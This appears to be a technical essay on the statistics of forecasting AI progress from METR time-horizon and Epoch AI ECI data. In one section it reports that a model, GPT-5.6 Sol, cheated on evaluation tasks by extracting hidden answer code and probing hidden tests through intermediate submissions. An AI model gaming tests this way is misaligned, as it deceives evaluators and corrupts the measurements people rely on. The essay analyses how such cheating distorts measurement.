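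When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates shifted even though the models' capabilities hadn't changed. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early estimates and higher recent ones made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, so the implied yearly growth rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

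### Measurement is worst at the frontier

The newest model's data point can shift the fitted line the most, and that model is often the one METR can measure least well. The intervals below come from Time Horizon 1.1, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 4.3 |
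| o3 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The suite measures a model best when the model's horizon is in the middle of the range of task lengths, with passes and failures on both sides. When the horizon is near the top of the range, the model fails too few tasks to show the length at which it stops succeeding. Of 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. The suite has few tasks longer than 16 hours and none longer than 30, so the data barely constrain the model's success curve for the longest tasks.

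METR wrote in a March 2026 note that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates of models' horizons, often shifting them by a factor of two in either direction. Replacing the logistic curve matters less, but most reasonable alternatives lower the estimates for recent models.

In one test, the note's analyst replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. Paradoxically, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve slope gently, and without them the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length. METR had pointed out in January that the curve has only two parameters, too few to fit the easy and hard ends separately.

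Task lengths are uncertain too. By the note's estimate, 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR has only guesses for most of the longest tasks. A list sorted by noisy estimates tends to have overestimates at the top, so many of these tasks are probably shorter than estimated. The note's rough correction would lower the latest models' horizons by about 30%, though the true effect could be anywhere from no change to a 60% reduction. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 would hardly change, so this bias makes the line steeper as well as higher.

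The suite's limits are now partly out of date. On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the updated suite includes much longer tasks, that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A working week is close to the 45 hours in the middle row of the start-date table, although the new suite isn't strictly comparable with the old one.

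### One model, three horizons

Even with longer tasks, someone still has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

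METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but removes all the data on several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

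The first and second estimates differ by 4.6 doublings. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the last point in the eleven-model series, switching between them would change the doubling time from 131 days to 101 and multiply a three-year forecast by about 15. The usual interval doesn't account for this difference, because it reflects chance variation in which tasks and attempts were sampled, not the rule for marking them. Using the long-term trend to judge a doubtful measurement is a sensible way to assess one model, but a point accepted because it agrees with the trend can't then count as new evidence for the trend.

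### Why slopes can be sturdier than levels

Even a large error doesn't change the slope if it makes every horizon too long by the same factor. Every point on the log scale moves up by the same distance, so the doubling time stays the same. The forecast date for any given horizon does change, but not by much when growth is fast. At one doubling every 131 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the date by about five months.

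In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how far this protection goes. METR's method treats each task's human time as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. The reanalysis carried uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the trend. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

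When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, even though the estimated time horizons of individual models changed by as much as 57%. This was partly because METR couldn't retest the three oldest models and used their old estimates in both trends. Points at the far left of the graph strongly affect the slope, so reusing these three helped keep it stable. Over the shorter period since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth.

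Errors that affect all models alike have little effect on the slope, but errors that grow or shrink along the series can change it much more. Even a small error in the slope eventually matters more than a large one in the level. After ten doublings, a 10% error in the doubling time makes the forecast date wrong by a full doubling time.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the measured trend. If the people who attempted day-long tasks worked twice as fast as those who attempted the shortest ones, the long tasks would have taken an ordinary expert twice as long as METR recorded. The measured rise from a 4-minute horizon to an 8-hour one, about seven doublings, would really be about eight, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be about 115. The public data aren't enough to check this, so ErnestScribbler has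 asked METR for the data that are needed.

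## Which statistical tests can choose between curves when data are few?

The two usual ways to guard against overfitting are to penalize extra parameters and to test the curve on data points held back from fitting. With only ten to thirty points, these methods can reject a badly wrong curve but can't reliably distinguish between curves that fit about equally well.

### Penalties for extra parameters

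The best-known penalized score is AIC, the Akaike information criterion. For a least-squares fit with normally distributed errors, Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, give it as

$$\text{AIC}=n\ln\hat\sigma^2+2K,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $e_i$ are the residuals and $K$ is the number of parameters. The size of the errors counts as a parameter too, so a straight line has $K=3$. Lower scores are better. In small samples AIC chooses complex curves too often, and AICc corrects this by raising the penalty. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, has a penalty that grows with the logarithm of $n$:

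$$\text{AICc}=\text{AIC}+\frac{2K(K+1)}{n-K-1},\qquad \text{BIC}=n\ln\hat\sigma^2+K\ln n.$$

Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless there are more than about 40 observations per parameter. Even a straight line would need about 120 models to reach that threshold, so AICc is the right version for any frontier series. The table gives the total penalty for series of 11 and 30 models.

| Curve | $K$ | AICc, 11 models | BIC, 11 models | AICc, 30 models | BIC, 30 models |
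|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| Quadratic or S-curve | 4 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Line with a breakpoint at an unknown date | 5 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 17.0 |

With data on eleven AI models, a quadratic beats a straight line on AICc only if it cuts the sum of squared residuals by at least 38%. On BIC, a 20% cut is enough. With thirty models, the thresholds are 9% for AICc and 11% for BIC, so BIC becomes the stricter score.

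Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb is that a curve within 2 points of the best has substantial support, one 4 to 7 points behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 points behind has essentially none.

AICc and BIC would often miss even a halving of the growth rate in a series as short as the eleven-model one from the previous section. Suppose the doubling time lengthens from 98 days to 196 over the two and a half years, with one record per quarter and independent errors of half a doubling. AICc would favor the quadratic over the straight line only about one time in four. BIC would do so about half the time, but it also picks the quadratic about 20% of the time when the trend is really straight, compared with 6% for AICc. With thirty models over the same period, AICc would detect the slowdown about two times in three.

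Real series are harder to judge because the formulas assume independent errors. When successive models share errors, a run of high or low residuals can look like a bend in the curve. The curves must also predict the same quantity, and Vehtari (2020) points out in *Cross-validation FAQ* that comparing fits on different scales requires a correction for the transformation. Before comparing the AICc of a fit in log minutes with that of a fit in plain minutes, the analyst must add $2\sum_i\ln y_i$ to the first, where $y_i$ are the horizons in minutes.

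Akaike derived his score to estimate how well a fitted model would predict a second sample from the same source. For a trend, that sample would cover the same years with new random errors, but a forecaster wants to predict later years.

### Leaving out one model at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation needs no formula for the penalty. The analyst removes one observation, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the missing value, and repeats this for every observation. Bayesian statisticians usually score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the value that turned up. For a bell-shaped prediction with centre $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the score is

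$$-\ln\!\big(s\sqrt{2\pi}\big)-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

With errors measured in doublings, a prediction that is wrong by one doubling scores −2.2 if $s$ was 0.5 and −1.4 if $s$ was 1. A perfect prediction scores −0.2 and −0.9 respectively. The score therefore penalizes inaccuracy, overconfidence and needlessly wide ranges.

The expected total of these scores on new data is the expected log predictive density, or ELPD. Leave-one-out estimates it by

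$$\widehat{\text{ELPD}}_{\text{loo}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid y_{-i}),$$

where $y_{-i}$ means all the data except observation $i$. To compare two curves, the analyst takes the difference $d_i$ between their scores on each observation and adds up the differences. The usual standard error of that total is $\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n-1}\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}$.

This standard error is too small when the series is short. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, explain that the scores aren't independent because each observation is used to predict all the others. They found the estimates least trustworthy when observations are few, when the data contain outliers, or when the models make similar predictions. Comparisons between curves fitted to a frontier series usually meet at least two of these conditions.

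*Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari and Bockting, 2025) compares four models of the energy content of milk in 17 primate species, a sample about the size of a series of frontier AI models. The best model, based on brain composition and body mass, scored 3.3 higher on predictive performance than a model with no predictors, with a standard error of 2.0. Taken at face value, that makes it 95% likely to be the better predictor. Vehtari and Bockting suggest doubling the standard error as a precaution, which lowers the probability to 80%. They conclude that the models show no practical or statistical difference in predictive performance. Their software prints a warning when a comparison has fewer than 100 observations, which would include every series of ten to thirty AI models.

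### Why leaving out a middle point doesn't test a forecast

When leave-one-out cross-validation removes a model from the middle of a series, the models on either side remain. Any curve that passes close to these neighbours will also pass close to the missing point, regardless of where the curve goes after the end of the series. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes leave-one-out on a time series as essentially a test of interpolation.

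The error-free S-curve from the previous section climbs from 10 to 90 over eleven quarterly values. When we leave out each value in turn and predict it with a straight line fitted to the other ten, the typical error is 3.3 points and the largest is 5.3. A straight line fitted to all eleven values and extended by five quarters is wrong by 38 points. The leave-one-out errors are much smaller because only the first and last predictions extrapolate, and they reach just one quarter beyond the remaining data.

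### Rolling-origin tests

A rolling-origin test copies the forecaster's task. The analyst fits the curve to the first $L$ observations, forecasts the next $M$, scores the forecast, adds one more observation to the fit and repeats. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, write the total score as

$$\text{ELPD}_{\text{lfo}}=\sum_{i=L}^{N-M}\ln p(y_{i+1},\dots,y_{i+M}\mid y_1,\dots,y_i),$$

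where $N$ is the length of the series. They tried it on 98 annual measurements of the water level of Lake Huron. Forecasts one year ahead scored −93.5, while leave-one-out gave −88.9, making the same model look better at forecasting than it was.

The drawback is that a short series allows few tests. If we require at least six models for the first fit, a series of eleven allows five forecasts of the next model but only one forecast of the next five. A series of thirty, with at least ten in the first fit, allows thirteen forecasts of the next eight models, which span two years at one record per quarter. But successive forecasts share most of their data and targets. To estimate the score's uncertainty, Bürkner and colleagues suggest using only every $M$th forecast, where $M$ is the number of models each forecast covers. Here $M$ is eight, which leaves two of the thirteen forecasts.

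With so few tests, a bad curve can pass by luck. A straight line through the first six points of the S-curve example forecasts 88 for the eleventh, close to the true value of 90. A line through all eleven points leads to the 38-point miss described above. The early forecast succeeded because the periods before and after the inflection point happened to have the same average slope. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results makes such luck more likely, so analysts should fix $L$ and $M$ beforehand or report every version they tried.

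Vehtari notes that splitting a time series into several groups and predicting each group jointly from the rest is likely to select models better than a rolling-origin test, because the results vary less. This holds even though the rolling-origin test matches the forecasting task more closely. The lower variability helps when the rival models differ within the observed period, but does little to distinguish two curves that separate only after the last data point.

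### Breakpoints found by searching

To test whether a trend changed slope on a known date, an analyst can fit a line with a bend at that date and see how many standard errors the change in slope is from zero. If the trend never changed, the result will exceed about 2 standard errors only 5% of the time. But an analyst who tries every date and keeps the one with the largest result has many chances to find a bend in noise.

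In papers of 1977 and 1987, the statistician Robert Davies showed how to allow for searching the data for the date of a bend. The usual theory fails because that date has no meaning if there is no bend, so Davies derived an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of the whole search. For a line with one bend, evenly spaced data and independent errors of known size, searching the middle 60% of the period can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 15%. To bring it back to 5%, the analyst needs a threshold of about 2.4 standard errors instead of 2.

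Donald Andrews published critical values in 1993 for the more general case in which a model's parameters jump at an unknown date. For one parameter and a search over the middle 70% of the data, the threshold is about 2.9 standard errors. These values assume data without a trend, so they don't apply directly to AI progress. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breakpoints, with a test for whether the data justify adding another. Analysts who use their method commonly require each segment to hold at least 15% of the observations. In a series of eleven models, that allows a segment of only two, and a line fitted to two models provides almost no evidence of a trend.

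All these critical values also rely on large samples. For a short series, simulation is safer. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series from a straight line with realistic, correlated errors, runs the full search on each, and counts how often a bend appears that is as strong as the one in the real data.

A date counts as named in advance only if the analyst chose it for a reason that came from outside the series. The release date of the first reasoning model could qualify, but not if the analyst chose it after noticing a bend in the chart. It is also unclear whether the April 2024 breakpoint that Epoch AI found in ECI meets this condition.

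### The ceiling of an S-curve

The equation behind a logistic S-curve shows why early data reveal so little about its ceiling:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right)y.$$

The percentage growth rate is $k(1-y/L)$. When $y$ reaches 5% of the ceiling $L$, this rate is only 5% lower than it was at the start. The four curves below all pass through 2 in year 0 and 13.1 in year 2.

| Ceiling | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
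|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 5.4 | 13.1 | 42 | 57 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 53 | 89 |
| 300 | 2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 71 | 204 |
| None (exponential) | 2 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 86 | 562 |

Over the first two years the curves never differ by more than about 5%, but by year 6 the highest forecast is ten times the lowest.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that if growth is purely exponential until $y$ reaches half the ceiling and slows only then, even perfect data from the first half cannot reveal the ceiling. A plain logistic curve can be used to estimate the ceiling from such early data only because its growth slows in proportion to $y$ from the start. If real growth doesn't follow that pattern, the precise estimate is what they call "spurious certainty".

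Sandberg and colleagues also ran an experiment with five noisy points, all before the inflection point of a curve with a ceiling of 1. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the analyst already knew the growth rate. These averages overstate how well the ceiling can be estimated from such data, because the analysis assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The middle of that range is the correct answer, so an analyst with no data would have estimated exactly 1. They also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than these averages suggest.

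Epidemiologists faced the same problem with COVID-19. *Predictability* (2020) fitted an epidemic model to Spanish data up to 29 March, before the peak. Its 95% range ran from a flattening epidemic to one still growing exponentially.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Modis (1994) reports that he and Alain Debecker fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. Time-horizon estimates are far less accurate than that. The rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't know whether the data have reached half of it.

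S-curve fits tend to place the ceiling too low. Modis (2007) warns of this in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, after many thousands of fits, and recommends refitting the curve with different weights on the points and keeping the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly. An inflection point near the end of the data, like the one Ge and colleagues found in METR's series, is therefore weak evidence that progress has passed its fastest point.

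### Averaging curves instead of choosing one

When no curve clearly wins, a forecaster can keep several and weight them. If $\Delta_i$ is how far a curve's AICc lies above the best one, its Akaike weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}.$$

Suppose a decelerating curve has the best score, an exponential is 1 point behind and a superexponential curve is 3 behind. Their weights are then 55%, 33% and 12%. If the curves forecast horizons of 4, 72 and 2,000 hours respectively, the weighted average is 270 hours, but averaging the logarithms with the same weights gives 22 hours. Reporting all three forecasts with their weights is more informative than reporting either average, because no curve predicts anything close to 22 or 270 hours.

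Stacking, another method, chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best leave-one-out score. Vehtari reports that it did better in experiments than computing weights from each model's own score. But both methods score curves on data from the observed period, so neither removes the interpolation problem.

A Bayesian forecaster also assigns each curve a probability before seeing the data. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is roughly $e^{\Delta/2}$ when one curve's BIC is better by $\Delta$. If the exponential's BIC is better by 1, the Bayes factor is 1.65. A forecaster who started at 70% for the exponential and 30% for a decelerating curve moves to 79% for the exponential, while one who started at 30% moves to only 41%. If the difference were 10, both would end above 98%. With a short series, a difference near 1 is much more common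 than one near 10, so the prior largely determines the forecast, and the forecaster should state and defend it.

A forecaster can also set a prior on the ceiling. Percentage scores have a known maximum, but for the time horizon the forecaster needs some other reason to favour one ceiling over another.

### Damping the trend

A forecaster can also continue the recent trend but shrink each successive gain by a fixed fraction. Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, gives the damped forecast $h$ steps ahead as

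$$\hat y_{T+h}=\ell_T+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_T,$$

where $\ell_T$ is the current level after smoothing out noise, $b_T$ is the current gain per step and $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\phi=1$, the forecast is a straight line. With any smaller value, it levels off at $\ell_T+b_T\phi/(1-\phi)$.

At one doubling every 131 days, the time horizon gains about 0.7 doublings per quarter. The table shows how damping changes the forecast.

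| $\phi$ per quarter | Growth over three years | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330-fold | unlimited |
| 0.98 | 160-fold | 34 doublings |
| 0.9 | 23-fold | 77-fold |
| 0.8 | 6-fold | 7-fold |

Damped trend modelling has a good record in business and economic forecasting. According to *Damped trend Modelling*, using it for every series in one large forecasting competition compared favourably with choosing a model for each series by information criteria.

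The textbook chapter *7.2 Trend methods* recommends keeping $\phi$ between 0.8 and 0.98, but the effect of a given value depends on the length of a time step. A $\phi$ of 0.9 per quarter is about 0.66 per year, so a forecaster who applies a value chosen for annual data to quarterly data damps the trend far too quickly. According to the chapter, a trend with $\phi$ close to 1 can't be distinguished from an undamped one, but a $\phi$ of 0.98 per quarter still halves the three-year forecast.

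## What happens when rival curves are fitted to the same thirteen models?

The ECI frontier series consists of thirteen reasoning models, each of which had the highest score of any reasoning model on release, according to Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The table below gives time in years since the release of o1-mini, and its last column gives each model's residual from a straight line fitted to all thirteen.

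| Model | Released | Years | ECI | 90% interval | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 0 | 136.64 | 133.0 to 138.0 | −0.7 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 0.26 | 142.67 | 140.9 to 143.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 0.55 | 144.63 | 142.6 to 147.3 | −0.4 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0.59 | 147.06 | 145.3 to 148.5 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 0.74 | 147.51 | 146.0 to 151.3 | −0.3 |
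| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 0.90 | 150.00 | fixed | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 1.07 | 150.29 | 148.9 to 152.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 1.18 | 153.06 | 151.3 to 155.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 1.25 | 155.07 | 153.0 to 157.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 1.40 | 156.22 | 153.7 to 159.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 1.48 | 158.55 | 156.1 to 161.2 | +0.3 |
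| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 1.61 | 161.71 | 159.0 to 164.9 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 1.74 | 162.48 | 159.3 to 165.8 | +0.5 |

### The first seven models

To a forecaster who had only the first seven models, up to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, progress would seem to be slowing. The best score rose by 17.6 points a year from o1-mini to o3, but by only 6.8 points a year from o3 to GPT-5 Pro. The next table shows three curves fitted to these seven points by least squares, with each curve's forecast for 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out and scored 162.5.

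| Curve | Fitted formula | Sum of squared residuals | Forecast for June 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $138.1+12.7t$ | 8.0 | 160.1 | −2.4 |
| Square-root | $136.2+13.5\sqrt{t}$ | 4.1 | 153.9 | −8.5 |
| Quadratic | $137.0+20.1t-7.0t^2$ | 3.6 | 150.7 | −11.8 |

Curves that fit the first seven models better make worse forecasts. The quadratic peaks in February 2026 and then falls, but a record score can't fall.

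A forecaster using AICc would have rejected the quadratic, because with only seven observations a fourth parameter adds a penalty of 14 points, and the closer fit offsets less than 6 of them. But AICc would not have helped them avoid the square-root curve, which has as many parameters as the line and scores 4.6 points better. If they had chosen between those two by Akaike weights, they would have put 91% on the square-root curve and 9% on the line.

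The prediction intervals wouldn't have helped much either. The square-root curve's 95% interval for June 2026 runs from 150.9 to 157.0, and the true score is 5.5 points above that range. The line's interval, 154.7 to 165.5, is almost twice as wide and contains the true score. The square-root curve's interval is narrower because its residuals are smaller.

Most of the square-root curve's advantage over the line comes from one model, o1-mini. A square-root curve is infinitely steep at its starting point, so it easily fits the six-point jump from o1-mini to o1 in three months. If we leave out o1-mini and refit, the two fit almost equally well, with sums of squared residuals of 2.99 for the line and 3.02 for the square-root curve. Their forecasts become 157.7 and 155.0, both too low.

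A forecaster in 2025 would have faced a slightly different test, because the scores have changed since then. Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, so results for new models and benchmarks can change the score of an old model that nobody has retested. For instance, the gap between o3 and GPT-5 has shrunk from 5.3 points to 2.9 since the 2025 edition. Someone looking at the index in October 2025 would probably have seen a weaker slowdown than the one in the table, and might have trusted the line more. A proper rolling-origin test needs an archive of the scores as they stood on each date.

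### All thirteen models

The straight line through all thirteen models is

$$\text{ECI}=137.3+14.2\,t.$$

The slope has a standard error of 0.6, so its 95% interval is roughly 12.8 to 15.6 points a year. The typical residual is 1.16 points, and $R^2$ is 0.98.

The square-root curve now fits badly. Its squared residuals add up to 72, against 14.7 for the line, and its AICc is 21 points worse. With six more models over eight months, its support fell from 91% to almost nothing. But this rules out only a very sharp slowdown, in which the pace halves between the third month and the end of the first year. A gentler slowdown is much harder to rule out.

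To look for a change of pace, we can fit the quadratic $y=a+bt+ct^2$, in which $c$ measures the bend. The pace of progress at time $t$ is $b+2ct$, so it changes by $2c$ points per year each year. Progress on the ECI scale is speeding up if $c$ is positive and slowing down if it is negative.

The best fit has $c=+1.3$, with a standard error of 1.2. The 95% interval runs from −1.5 to +4.1, so the data don't show which way the curve bends. The quadratic reduces the sum of squared residuals from 14.7 to 13.2, which isn't enough to justify the extra parameter. The line's AICc is lower by 3.0 points, and its BIC is lower by 1.2.

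This does not show that the trend is straight. The next table shows the curve refitted with the bend fixed at each end of the interval, at zero and at the best estimate.

| Bend $c$ | Pace in Sep 2024 | Pace in Jun 2026 | Forecast, Jun 2027 | Forecast, Jun 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 16.8 a year | 11.7 a year | 172 | 179 |
| 0 (line) | 14.2 | 14.2 | 176 | 190 |
| +1.3 (best fit) | 11.8 | 16.4 | 180 | 201 |
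| +4.1 | 6.9 | 21.0 | 189 | 222 |

The thirteen models fit both a pace that fell by 30% over the period and one that tripled. The forecasts for June 2027 differ by up to 17 points. At Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, that means task lengths that differ by a factor of about 11. By June 2028 the forecasts differ by up to 43 points, more than the 26 points between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5.

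The line's 95% prediction interval for June 2027 is 172.5 to 179.7, much narrower than the quadratic's 171 to 190, because the line fixes $c$ at zero. Anyone who chooses the line for its lower AICc and then quotes its interval leaves out most of the uncertainty without having learned anything new about the bend.

### Where the series starts

Starting the series with o1-mini seems reasonable, since it was one of the first two reasoning models, but the estimated bend depends heavily on that choice. Without o1-mini, the bend rises from +1.3 to +4.1, with a standard error of 1.4. The curve with the better AICc also changes from a steady trend to an accelerating quadratic, which leads by 3.4 points.

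o1-mini's score is also among the less certain in the table. Its interval runs from 133.0 to 138.0, and lowering the score to 133.0 would change the bend from +1.3 to −1.0.

The slope is far less sensitive, changing only from 14.2 to 13.9 points a year when o1-mini is left out. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which starts its recent trend in April 2024 and uses an earlier edition of the scores, puts the pace at about 15. All these fits give a similar average pace for the frontier, but that average is little help in judging whether the pace is now rising or falling.

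### How long it takes to see a bend

The bend, $c$, is hard to measure because a straight line can fit most of a gentle curve. Only the part of $t^2$ that a line can't fit helps estimate $c$. If $q_i$ is that remainder for model $i$ and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the errors, the standard error of $c$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{\sum q_i^2}$.

For $n$ evenly spaced models over a period of $T$ years, we can work this out directly. Measure time from the middle of the period, so that it runs from $-T/2$ to $T/2$. By symmetry, the best line through $t^2$ is then flat, at the average height $T^2/12$, and the leftover part is $t^2-T^2/12$. Its average square is

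$$\frac{T^4}{80}-\frac{T^4}{144}=\frac{T^4}{180},$$

so $\sum q_i^2$ is about $nT^4/180$ and

$$\text{SE}(c)\approx\frac{\sigma}{T^2}\sqrt{\frac{180}{n}}.$$

For the thirteen models, the approximation gives 1.4, a little above the 1.2 from the actual fit, because it slightly overestimates the value for short series.

If developers set $r$ records a year, then $n$ is about $rT$, and the formula becomes

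$$\text{SE}(c)\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{180}{r}}\;T^{-2.5}.$$

Doubling the length of the series therefore divides the standard error by about 5.7, while doubling the number of models within the same period divides it by only 1.4. A forecaster who wants to know the shape of the curve has little alternative to waiting for later models.

How long we would have to wait depends on the size of the bend. If the pace dropped steadily from 14.2 points a year to 7.1 over two years, it would fall by 3.55 points a year each year, so $c$ would be about −1.8. With these thirteen models, the standard error of $c$ is 1.2, so a slowdown this large would reach statistical significance only about one time in four.

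At seven records a year, close to the actual rate, the series must cover about 2.1 years for an even chance of detecting the slowdown and about 2.4 years for an 80% chance. The thirteen models cover 1.74 years. If the slowdown had been present since September 2024, the chance of detecting it would reach 80% by about February 2027. Doubling the number of records a year would cut the time needed for an 80% chance by only 13%, and halving the errors would cut it by 24%.

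That is the easy case, in which the slowdown starts with the first model. A slowdown that begins after a steady period is harder to detect. If the pace held at 14.2 points a year until June 2026 and only then began its two-year decline, a forecaster who knew the starting date would need another 1.3 years of records for an even chance of detecting it and about 1.5 for an 80% chance. By then the pace would already have dropped to about 9 points a year. A forecaster who also had to find the starting date would need even longer.

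All these waits assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for several reasons. Ten of the thirteen models come from OpenAI, and o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are heavier-duty versions of the models one row above them. The models also share benchmarks. The published intervals imply errors of about 1.4 points on average, but the residuals are typically only 1.16 points, even though they also include any real unevenness in progress. Errors that rise and fall together would explain this difference.

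Neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.03, but thirteen points are too few to measure this well, and a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce that figure. If correlated errors made the bend 1.7 times as uncertain, as they did for the slope of the simulated eleven-model series, the wait for an 80% chance would grow from 2.4 years to about 3.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed, so they have no uncertainty. The other models' intervals describe their position relative to these two. Measuring either one badly would shift or stretch the whole scale. Stretching would change the slope, but neither change could turn a straight line into a curve.

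### What the later models did

Several models have set new records since the thirteen-model table was compiled, so the line can be given a small test on data not used to fit it. Claude Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), when the line was at 165.2. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By late October its score was 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Both scores are about as close to the line as those of the models used to fit it.

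The next result was much further from the line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a score of 174. The line gives 167.9 for that date, with a simple 95% prediction interval from 164.8 to 171.0. Epoch AI's own 90% interval reaches to about 173.9, which puts the result at the very edge of what a steady trend would produce. That interval is wider because Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores, so it includes uncertainty about the scores as well as scatter around the line.

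Adding this point to the thirteen raises the estimate of $c$ from +1.3 to +3.2, with a standard error of 0.9. The quadratic now has the better AICc by 6.5 points, whereas the line was ahead by 3.0 before. The line through all fourteen models forecasts 179 for June 2027, and the quadratic forecasts 187. If we also include Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, the quadratic's AICc lead drops to 4.3 points.

That result rests on one model at the end of the series, where a single point can shift the fitted curve the most, though I would not be surprised to see someone publish it as proof of acceleration.

 

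If the true score of Claude Fable 5.2 were 171, the quadratic's lead in the fourteen-model comparison would fall from 6.5 points to 2.0. An error of that size is plausible, given the intervals of other recent models. Bogaart and colleagues themselves call the score "just one data point". It also comes from a newer edition of the index than the other thirteen scores, because Epoch AI changed its scoring method that month. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, but GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November.

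The highest ECI scores are also the hardest to measure, because strong models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. In a toy model from the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The new method counts perfect scores as 99.9%, because the formula can't handle 100%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on where Epoch AI sets that limit.

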